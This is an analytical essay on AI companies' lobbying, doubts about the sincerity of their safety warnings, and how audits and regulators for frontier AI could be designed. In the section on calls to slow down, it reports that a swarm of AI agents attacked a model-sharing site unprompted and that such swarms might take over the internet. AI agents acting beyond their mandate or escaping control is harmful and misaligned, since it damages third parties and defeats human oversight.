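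OpenAI's lobbyists fought a bill that the charity Common Sense Media sponsored in 2025, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that October, the charity blamed the technology lobby in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025). Three months later, it merged its ballot measure with OpenAI's.

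Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the joint measure itself. The measure would have required companies to estimate users' ages and give parents controls, banned advertising aimed at children, and required independent safety audits. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) reported that enforcement by the attorney general replaced the right of families to sue, which the charity had originally proposed.

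Other child-safety groups objected. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* describes a letter that two of them circulated to lawmakers. The two groups warned that the measure would exempt AI companies from existing consumer protections, and that its definition of "severe harms" left out emotional distress caused by a chatbot. John Bennett, of one of the groups, complained that Common Sense had negotiated with OpenAI alone. If voters approved the measure, changing it would take two thirds of the legislature, so a weak rule could have been very hard to strengthen.

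In March a larger coalition asked OpenAI to withdraw completely. EPIC (2026), a privacy organization in the coalition, said that the measure protected OpenAI rather than children. EPIC noted that at least seven families had sued the company over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations. OpenAI thus had an obvious interest in limiting lawsuits, but readers could check most of the objections against the measure's text without judging OpenAI's motives.

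The measure never reached the ballot, and lawmakers took up the issue instead. Later in March, Common Sense Media's *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids from Unsafe AI* (2026) praised three legislators for "doing what the industry has refused to do". On September 10, Newsom signed a set of bills that included limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026).

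Nobody knows whether voters would have trusted a measure from OpenAI and a children's charity. The charity might have reassured them, much as cancer charities made it easier to vote for the tobacco law that Philip Morris wanted. But voters would also have heard from other children's advocates, who wanted a stronger rule. In this case, suspicion of the company did not prevent regulation, and critics used that suspicion to argue for more regulation.

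### AI money in the 2026 midterms

AI companies and their investors also spent money on candidates. Leading the Future, the industry-aligned group that few people had heard of in April, opposes strict state laws on AI. It got much of its funding from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic funded the other side, giving $20 million in February to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Public First Action is unrelated to the London polling firm Public First.

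This division makes the source cue less useful than the one in 1988. In 1988 most insurers were on the same side, so a voter who knew that "the insurance companies" opposed a measure knew nearly everything they needed. A candidate funded by an AI company could want strict rules or hardly any, so the cue helps only voters who know which company is paying and what it wants. A voter who distrusts every AI company may conclude only that both sides are serving their funders.

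The money did become an issue in at least one contest. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the state's AI safety law. Bores presented the group's opposition as a reason to support him. The group's allies ran advertisements attacking his earlier job at the software company Palantir, whose products immigration authorities use, rather than his AI law. That choice would make sense if the industry expected voters to like safety rules.

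The committees' money probably mattered little to most voters, since far more of them prioritized the cost of living than AI.

### Data centers, and what else voters were deciding

The industry's clearest defeats of 2026 came in local votes on data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. CNBC counted 41 measures to restrict construction on ballots in 10 states on November 3. Voters sided against data centers in nearly all of them, Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). According to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026), the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

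Distrust of technology companies may have contributed, since most people in the USC survey did not trust them at all on data centers. But opponents of the projects complained mainly about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Someone who trusted the company could still vote against a data center that would raise their electricity bill.

Opinions about AI itself may also affect these votes. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, a ban on local data centers lost its majority when the alternative included AI safety rules. Some people may therefore be voting against data centers because a local ballot gives them no other way to vote on AI. The votes cannot show how many, because a ballot records only yes or no.

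Local costs shaped the insurance vote as well. Early returns showed more than 60% support for Proposition 103 in Los Angeles, where premiums were high. San Diego County, where premiums were lower, voted heavily against it. Insurers had told people outside Los Angeles that the measure might raise their rates. Voters in both places knew the same industry, so their votes more likely differed because of what they expected to pay than because of how they judged the industry's motives.

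Party loyalty can also hide the effect of voters' suspicion about motives. The five insurance measures were unusually good for studying other cues because neither major party had aligned itself with any of them. Elections between candidates are much worse for this purpose, because a voter who resents an AI company's donations to a candidate may still prefer that candidate's position on taxes or abortion.

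Comparing campaigns by industry spending does not solve the problem, because companies spend most on the votes they are afraid of losing. Heavy spending can therefore accompany a poor result even when every advertisement helps. Towns voting on data center measures would be a good place to test the effect of telling only some voters who is paying for the campaign, since residents already know what the building would cost them.

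## The dispute over AI companies' motives, and the record of what they did

Voters can often find out who paid for a campaign, but they have to rely on other people's theories about why. The best-known theory about AI companies is that they frighten the public to obtain rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to comply with. This theory does not fit their lobbying very well, because since 2022 the companies have mostly tried to weaken strict rules and have endorsed milder ones. That record is also a reason to be suspicious of them, but it is an argument for tougher rules rather than for no rules.

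### From a Senate hearing to a feud

On May 16, 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license the most capable AI models. The agency would set safety standards and could revoke the license of a company that broke them, and outside experts would audit the models. Altman also asked Congress to spare small companies and open-source projects. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them. Altman told the senators that he owned no equity in OpenAI, but he later acknowledged having held a small indirect stake through an investment fund.

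Three weeks later the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the story of the bootleggers and Baptists to AI in an essay called *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). In his version, the Baptists were people who sincerely feared the technology, and the bootleggers were chief executives who wanted the government to approve a few AI suppliers and protect those suppliers from startups and open-source software. He warned that the bootleggers are the ones who usually get what they want.

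Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain and once taught Altman at Stanford, made a similar accusation that October in the Australian Financial Review. He said some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source models, and were spreading fear of human extinction to justify laws that would damage those models.

Andreessen and Ng's argument that licensing would favor large AI companies does not depend on whether Altman was lying. If meeting the conditions of a license cost $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a startup with $20 million would spend half. Regulators would also have to ask the leading companies what a dangerous model looks like, since hardly anyone else had experience building one. Andreessen and Ng both invested in startups, so they also had a conflict of interest, but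 a reader can follow the argument without trusting them.

The dispute became more personal in October 2025, after Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of where AI was heading. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was chiefly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting startups.

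Amodei replied a week later that Anthropic had no reason to harm startups, because tens of thousands of them were its customers. He also pointed out that the California safety law Anthropic had just supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. The exemption is the better argument because anyone can check it. A law that exempts startups cannot do much to shut them out, though it could still burden a large competitor that gives its models away.

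### Calls to slow down, before and after a share sale

In September, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, Amodei (2026) called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His reasons were that AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could be able to take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

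Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier developer, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI development, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. Amodei also wrote that he had not asked for a slowdown in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers by studying them.

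Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had all endorsed a slower pace. But neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). By late October, lawmakers and the White House saw AI leaders as a political liability, Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs*.

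*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks asked why the companies needed the government's permission to slow down. Amodei had already partly answered this by arguing that a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful one, and that competitors who agree on a pace may break antitrust law, which forbids many agreements between rivals. He therefore wanted the government to mediate talks between the companies about pace, or at least allow them.

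Sacks saw that as a request for permission to form a cartel, and his suspicion is reasonable. If two companies each spent $10 billion a year trying to overtake the other, and both cut their spending in half, each would save $5 billion and neither would lose ground. Amodei himself wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Keeping that advantage makes it easier for companies to agree to a slowdown, but it also makes their agreement weak evidence that they care about safety, since a company interested only in profit could agree too.

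The conservative columnist Erick Erickson made the free-market case in more detail in *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026). He recalled that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, approved no new major carriers in 40 years. He also noted that Amodei, in his essay, asked for transparency and audits but left out product liability, the rule that a company must pay for harm its products cause. An audit costs a startup nearly as much as a large company, while liability grows with the harm a company does. On this view, a company that really wanted to reduce the danger would ask for liability.

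Erickson also looked at who funds AI safety groups. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, saying the industry was "gambling with our lives". The first three accounts to spread Coxon's announcement belonged to people whose groups receive money through a fund that directs donations from Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor. Coxon had also held a scholarship from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, another early investor. Erickson concluded that Anthropic's owners are paying for the movement that wants to regulate it.

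The financial links are relevant, but they have two possible explanations. The investors may fund safety groups to protect their shares, or they may have bought the shares because they were already worried about AI. Tallinn was funding research on AI risk years before Anthropic existed, which suggests that his worry came first. Another check is whether safety groups support what Anthropic asks for, and several of them attacked its draft bill a month after Erickson's column.

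Other critics focused on Anthropic's market position. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) argued that the word "frontier" sounded like statesmanship but served to keep competitors out. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argued that Anthropic could not afford to let AI become a more competitive business unless its revenue kept accelerating.

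By contrast, Noah and Karpf, both critics of corporate power, want AI rules but do not want AI companies to write them. Karpf pointed out that the Federal Trade Commission could already be much tougher on AI companies, an option its former chair Lina Khan has raised. He also doubted that METR, the non-profit Amodei suggested as an evaluator, could restrain Anthropic. He cited the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and too many ties to Anthropic, and that the company could withdraw METR's access at any time.

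Karpf's objection to METR overlaps with that of Sacks, who called METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". But Sacks saw these ties as a reason to reject the regulatory framework that the companies wanted, while Karpf concluded that a government must force companies to admit evaluators.

Anthropic held its initial public offering on November 19, which the Associated Press called the biggest ever. Eleven days later Amodei published his second essay, which proposed a federal law with required risk assessments, outside tests, evaluators inside companies and limits on speed. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a chilly reception outside Anthropic, and Sacks again alleged regulatory capture.

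Amodei repeated the September essay's message after the share sale, which is weak evidence that he is sincere. He would have had less reason to do so if the essay had been only an advertisement for the shares. But Anthropic's founders kept large holdings, so the share price still mattered to them, and going quiet straight after the sale would have looked terrible.

Karpf remarked that people who consider Amodei the good AI executive will read his essay as responsible leadership, while those who consider him a huckster will read it as more salesmanship. Interpretations also differed in December, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, concluded that the companies did not trust themselves or one another. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quoted that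 conclusion but added that perhaps the companies just wanted to block new competitors.

### The defenders' case

People who defend the warnings point out that most leaders of large technology companies have played down the danger. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg called fears of an AI takeover more hysterical than valid. Jeff Bezos called such fears overhyped in 2018, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told WIRED in 2023 that he was not at all worried about the arrival of AI as capable as people. Elon Musk was the main exception. If talk of extinction were a good way for big companies to make money, more of their leaders would presumably have joined in.

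This is a good reply to the claim that the whole technology industry invented the danger, but a weaker one to the narrower charge that the warnings benefit OpenAI and Anthropic. Both sell access to closed models, whereas Meta gave its models away for years and Amazon and Microsoft sell computing power to many AI developers. A rule could help one kind of company and hurt another, so their leaders might say different things even if they all cared only about profit.

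People also warned about AI before companies profited from it. The mathematician Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control eventually. Altman wrote in February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

Altman became more optimistic as OpenAI grew. In late 2023 he said he did not think humanity would go extinct, and his September 2024 blog post on the future did not mention the possibility. In May 2025, two years after asking senators for a licensing agency, he told another Senate committee that it would be disastrous to make companies get government approval before releasing a model.

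A critic could say that Altman exaggerated the danger while he needed investors and talented staff, and stopped when he no longer needed them. A defender could say that he was always worried, but that running a large company gave him reasons to keep quiet. We cannot tell from his statements which is right. If the defender is right, commercial pressure led Altman to warn people too little, and listeners who took his interests into account when judging his later statements should have concluded that the danger was greater than he admitted.

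Public fear also hurts the companies. Several AI chief executives privately told Axios that they were afraid of a movement to ban AI. According to Erickson, CNBC reported before the share sale that Anthropic would list a backlash against AI among the risks to its business. Companies list almost every risk they can think of in share-sale documents, so this does not show how much the fear harms them. But it is harder to believe that frightening the public is simply good for business when a company lists the backlash as a risk.

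Finally, some of the people who warn about AI do not work for an AI company. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, said in an October 2026 interview with the newsletter Transformer that people who prioritize safety should leave frontier AI companies. Bengio runs a non-profit that needs donations, so he has interests too. But he is plainly not trying to help Anthropic or OpenAI, and a listener who distrusts both companies can consider his reasons instead.

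### What the companies lobbied for

OpenAI's lobbying in Europe is an early counterexample to the claim that leading AI companies want strict rules to shut out their rivals. In a paper sent to European officials in September 2022, while they were drafting the AI Act, the company argued that GPT-3, its best-known language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system. That label would have brought extra legal duties. TIME published the paper in June 2023. The draft that the European Parliament approved that year did not treat all general-purpose AI as high-risk and gave its makers a lighter set of duties.

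OpenAI said officials had asked for its comments and that it supported the AI Act's aims. Still, eight days after his Senate testimony, Altman said the company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the law. He withdrew the threat two days later. A company can honestly want one kind of regulation and object to another, but Altman's requests in Washington placed no burden on OpenAI at the time, whereas the European law was close to passing.

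California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, is a better test because several companies took a position on the same text. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut a model down, and the state's attorney general could have sued them over catastrophic harm. Few startups could afford to train such a model, and the bill would have created some of the liability that Erickson thinks AI companies avoid.

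OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did Ng and Andreessen's investment firm, so several of the companies accused of wanting strict rules were on the same side as their accusers. Anthropic asked for changes, including dropping a proposed new state agency and barring lawsuits filed before any harm had occurred. After the legislature made many of these changes, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

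The table compares the positions of OpenAI and Anthropic on SB 1047 and two later state laws.

| State bill | Main duties for large developers | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Safety plans, an ability to shut models down, lawsuits over catastrophic harm | Opposed it | Asked for changes, then cautiously favored it |
| California's SB 53 (2025, now law) | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Did not endorse it, and asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead | Endorsed it |
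| Illinois's SB 315 (2026, now law) | Frameworks, incident reports and yearly outside audits | Endorsed it | Endorsed it |

The companies were more willing to support bills that required less of them. Anthropic already published a safety framework when it endorsed SB 53, so the law required little new work. Someone who thinks the company was insincere can easily explain the endorsement as a way to get good publicity with little effort. Its cautious support for SB 1047 is harder to explain that way, since most of the industry opposed the bill and it could have led to expensive lawsuits. But Anthropic gave that support only after the legislature had weakened the bill.

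Companies can also use suspicion of motives against people who want to regulate them. In 2025, during a lawsuit between Musk and OpenAI, OpenAI's lawyers subpoenaed Encode, a small advocacy group that had campaigned for SB 53, for information about any support from Musk and for its communications about the bill. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that Musk did not fund the group and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. Even if Musk had funded Encode, lawmakers could have judged SB 53 on its text.

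Anthropic's leaked federal bill is the most damaging evidence against the company. According to Stanciuc, the government could have blocked a model under the bill only by convincing a federal court that it posed an imminent and catastrophic risk. Hashim quotes Calvin's complaint that the court would have had to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, but not the harm the public might suffer without one. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, expected evaluators to compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits, because the draft set no standards for them.

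The draft also gave the Commerce Department no power to update the rules, so only Congress could strengthen them. This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. If Congress is that slow, the draft was a poor way to regulate a technology that changes every few months.

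The draft's weak audits and slow court process would protect every developer of dangerous models, so shutting out small rivals is not the most likely motive for it. Hashim thinks Anthropic was defending itself against an administration that had targeted it unpredictably. He quotes Zvi Mowshowitz's view that the company feared enforcement against itself more than a government unable to enforce rules on everyone. Despite the draft's weaknesses, Hashim considered it better than the rival FRONTIER Act on companies' security and on models that escape their developers' control.

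Other companies also seem to want protection from officials. Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, described executives who had supported Trump's promises of deregulation and then called his improvised crackdown on AI worse than anything his predecessor had proposed. A company in that position may want a law to limit what officials can do. That motive is selfish, but predictable rules could still be good for everyone if they were strict enough.

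In the reply that Mowshowitz reprints, Anthropic's Anthony Cimino said the draft's omissions were partly because some ideas about pace were too new to turn into legislative language. Amodei's November essay went further than the draft by calling for speed limits. But he published it after weeks of criticism, and an essay commits the company to less than a bill it gives to lawmakers.

### Studies of industry influence

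A few well-known bills may give a misleading picture of how companies influence policy. Wei and colleagues asked 17 experts on AI policy how the industry does it. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing what officials regard as a problem. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, 10 the industry's influence over academic research, and nine its control of information. The experts mostly feared that regulatory capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that emphasized some goals at the expense of others. These were opinions rather than measurements of influence, but they are closer to Karpf's worry than to Andreessen's.

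In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that companies that develop their own tests and safety techniques can steer officials towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. Even if a company's test is good, the company may still benefit if lawmakers accept it in place of a legal requirement.

In his November essay, Amodei describes much the same process as a success. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits do this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and also asks for legislation. Whether the race helps or hinders regulation depends on whether lawmakers treat the voluntary practices as a minimum to build on or as a reason not to act.

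Another worry is that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. When an American agency plans a rule, it usually has to invite public comments and consider them. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues collected the comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from 10 federal agencies. They removed short comments, near-duplicates and a few other kinds of file, which left 2,664 of 13,698. They used language models to find the sources each remaining comment cited.

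In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups. Universities, governments and civil society organizations cited significantly more research and legal sources. Organizations of every kind cited their own work, but a small cluster made over half of these self-citations. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that the industry captures regulators through public comments alone.

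Companies could still have influence that a count of citations would miss. A developer may describe unpublished results from its own models, which nobody else can cite or check, or its lobbyists may meet officials in private. Tran and colleagues mention earlier research in which comments from businesses had a disproportionate effect on final rules. They also cite a study of 854 federal rules in which agencies made no change to the binding text in about two thirds of the cases where they referred to comments. Agencies may mention a company's comment mainly to protect themselves in court.

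These studies make it less likely that companies are winning the argument by giving officials large amounts of evidence, at least in public. They provide no evidence about why any particular company supports a rule.

### Acts that cost something

An act shows sincerity only if an insincere person would have been less likely to do it. Daniel Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI in April 2024 passes this test well. A researcher who had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, even though he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. After journalists reported on such agreements, OpenAI said it would not enforce them, and he kept the shares.

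Kokotajlo refused to sign when he expected to lose the money, so the fact that he didn't lose it does not make his decision less impressive. Someone who didn't believe the warnings would very probably have signed, so his refusal is evidence that he meant what he said about OpenAI, though not that he was right.

Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is harder to interpret. Coxon had worked there for no more than four months, according to Erickson, and new employees of technology companies usually have to stay a year before they own any shares. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive story 18 minutes before Coxon's announcement, which drew 165 million views. That publicity would have suited someone who wanted attention, but also someone who wanted to warn as many people as possible. Coxon also gave up a well-paid job and publicly accused a former employer, which can make it difficult to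 find another job.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed with Coxon and, according to Trent, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Few companies would let a senior employee say this about their product. But people who believe that Anthropic profits from fear would expect it to allow such statements, so Hubinger's comment will not persuade the most suspicious.

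Signing the July 2026 letter about the pace of AI was a smaller sacrifice than resigning. Its 1,171 signatories included founders and chief scientists, so an ordinary employee who signed was unlikely to annoy their boss, and an insincere one might well have signed to fit in. In 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies signed a public letter supporting SB 1047. Those at OpenAI, Google and Meta were contradicting their employers, which makes their signatures better evidence of what they believed. Both letters are also evidence against the idea that the warnings are a marketing campaign, because so many people with inside knowledge would be unlikely to join one without any of them revealing it.

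Companies can make sacrifices too. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. For example, in the summer of 2022 it had an early version of its chatbot Claude but decided not to release it, partly for fear of starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and gained a large advantage. Few outsiders knew about Anthropic's decision at the time, so it is hard to explain as publicity. But the company may also have had ordinary doubts about whether the product was ready, and it has since benefited from telling the story.

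Anthropic's structure is meant to make such decisions easier. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and the trustees are not allowed to own shares in the company directly. Founders who wanted only money and power would probably not have created a body that could replace the directors who support them. But a reputation for responsibility helps Anthropic attract staff and customers, so even an insincere founder would have a reason to accept that risk.

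The founders also kept a lot of control. Fortune reported in October 2026 that a single share, held through a company the seven co-founders own, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the trust's choice of directors. This protects them from shareholders who would put profit before safety, but also from anyone else who disagrees with them. The trust would be more convincing evidence if it had overruled the company on something expensive.

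The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares in Anthropic. A founder with $10 billion would give away $8 billion and keep $2 billion, so the pledge would cause little hardship. Someone who cared mainly about personal wealth would be unlikely to make it unless they planned to break it, but someone who cared about influence might make it gladly. Donating $8 billion brings a lot of influence, and the founders can donate their shares without losing control of the company.

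The pledge also leaves the conflict of interest in place. If Anthropic doubles in value, the founders will have twice as much to give to the causes they believe in. A generous founder may therefore be more eager for the company to grow than a selfish one, who might be satisfied with a few billion dollars. Any donations to AI safety groups would add to the suspicion that those groups depend on the company's owners.

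Critics can also look for sacrifices that a company declined to make. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's share sale, which it says Amodei was not worried enough to delay. A delay would have been expensive, so an insincere company would have been reluctant to agree to one. But a sincere chief executive could also have decided against it, because it might have left Anthropic with less money for safety research without slowing any of its competitors. Going ahead with the sale is modest evidence that Anthropic puts commercial plans first when they conflict with caution, but it is hardly any evidence about whether the danger is real.

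## Writing rules that do not depend on trusting their backers

Legislators do not have to decide whether Amodei or Altman is sincere if they can write a rule that works even if neither is. They can choose which companies the rule covers, who checks those companies, who makes the decisions, whose views count, and what the companies asking for the rule give up. There is much more evidence on whether these choices make rules work better than on whether they make the public more willing to accept them. People in the Kellogg's experiments gave little credit to safeguards they had only read about.

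### Who bears the burden

A law that exempts small companies can do little to shut them out, as Amodei argued in defending California's law. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, likewise applies its main duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

A company with little revenue can still build a dangerous model. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet* raises this objection to the Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. The paper gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's company, which could escape the draft's audits because it had nothing to sell yet. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft counted a company as a frontier developer only if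 its revenue exceeded $50 million, whereas the state laws use revenue only to identify which frontier developers are large.

In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the oversight part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers, each with all the duties of the tier below:

- A frontier developer has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents.
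- A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit.
- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. It must also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its precautions are adequate.

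A company had to meet both the revenue test and the spending test to leave the lowest tier, so one that spent $20 billion and sold nothing would have stayed there. Spending alone would be a better test, because a company that can spend $10 billion on AI can afford an audit.

The threshold for computing power has a different weakness, which is that it can miss dangerous models as developers become more efficient. Suppose the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves each year. A model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 0.5 × 10²⁶ in two years and fall outside the law, though it would be just as dangerous. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) required officials to review the thresholds at least every two years but allowed only increases. That protects small companies from a falling threshold, but it also prevents officials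 from covering a small company whose models have become dangerous.

Officials could instead raise or lower the threshold depending on what models can do in tests. But then a startup would not know in advance whether the law would apply to it, and large companies would have one more decision to lobby about.

### Who checks

An auditor who depends on a company for work has a reason to go easy on it. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, so it matters what "independent" means in practice. The best evidence comes from a trial on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, which the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published in 2013.

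Gujarat already required its more polluting factories to have a yearly audit, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers took 473 factories and randomly selected 233 for a new system, which ran for two years:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, which was high enough to cover a proper audit.
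- Independent engineers measured the pollution again at some of the factories.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories they audited also cut pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest factories cut the most. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest people. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment.

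An invented example shows why having a regulator assign auditors' clients could matter so much. An auditor has four clients, each of which pays $5 million a year. The auditor will lose a client by writing a critical report about it, and will lose all four if caught writing a false one. Honesty costs $5 million and getting caught costs $20 million, so lying is more profitable unless the chance of getting caught is above 25%. If a regulator assigns the clients, a critical report costs the auditor nothing, so even a small chance of getting caught makes honesty more profitable.

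The trial tested all the changes together, so it cannot show which of them mattered most. Pollution is also easier to measure than the danger of an AI model. An engineer can catch an auditor who writes down the wrong number, but it is harder to catch one who writes a vague, reassuring opinion.

The July FRONTIER Act would have left the old Gujarat arrangement largely in place. A developer would have hired its own auditor and could have paid it, although neither could have had a financial interest in the other. The bill did offer some protection against lenient verifiers, since a verifier would have lost its license if it had verified a model with inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This resembles the penalty in the example, but the bill's penalty might have come only after something had gone wrong. Short additions to the text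 could have required random assignment and a common fund.

The government could also do the testing itself. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for licensed private verifiers because adequate tests do not exist yet and someone has to develop them quickly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that only about five frontier developers exist, so government testing could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from nothing.

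Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, wants verifiers to compete and to be accountable for real-world results, according to a statement in Capitol Releases. Competition should improve verifiers' work if the government chooses among them, but if developers choose, it may reward the least demanding verifier. Voters tend to prefer independent experts to a federal agency, but a company can call experts independent even when it pays them.

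Stricter checks also expose more of a company's secrets. NetChoice, the trade group that opposed the Illinois audits, said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the audits and data-sharing in the June draft could endanger trade secrets. The risk is real because a verifier who visits several rivals could carry ideas between them. Lawmakers can reduce it with confidentiality rules, but those rules make it harder for outsiders to judge the verifier's work.

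### Who decides

In 1954, Congress made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both encouraging companies to build nuclear power plants and licensing those plants for safety. By the early 1970s, critics were accusing it of playing down doubts about reactor safety, including some raised by its own experts. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, giving licensing and safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to a separate agency.

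The split did not change the regulator's habits quickly. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the new agency, which had inherited much of its staff from its predecessor. There is also no good evidence that the split made the public trust nuclear power more, since the accident followed within five years. Separation removes an obvious conflict of interest, but officials can remain sympathetic to an industry they no longer have to promote.

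A regulator with no duty to promote an industry may also become too cautious, because people blame it for accidents but rarely for the benefits lost when plants are not built. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved no construction of new reactors between 1978 and 2012. High costs and weak demand for electricity were important reasons, so the gap does not measure excessive caution, but the nuclear industry has long complained that licensing is slow and expensive.

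All three AI bills would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to help American business grow. The department already contains the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models and acts as the industry's main contact in government. CAISI's testing expertise is a good reason to build on it, but someone worried about industry capturing the regulator would prefer an independent agency whose head the Commerce Secretary could not overrule.

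Limits on moving between regulator and industry address the temptation for officials to favor a company they hope to work for. American law already bars many senior officials from lobbying their former agency for a year after leaving. The evidence on whether such hopes distort decisions is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But a 2015 study by Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, were generally tougher if they later left for private law firms, perhaps because toughness showed off their skill.

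A long ban on industry work after leaving government would be expensive in AI, because few people understand frontier models and companies pay far more than the government does. An expert who expects to earn $1 million a year in industry and $200,000 in government could lose $1.6 million under a two-year ban. The government could pay more, or bar former officials only from working for companies whose models they had judged.

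In their 2014 edited collection, *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Daniel Carpenter and David Moss warn against seeing capture everywhere. They want critics to show that a rule has shifted away from the public interest and that the industry intended that shift and worked to bring it about. As Tran and colleagues note, Carpenter argues that the fact that a rule matches one group's preferences does not prove capture.

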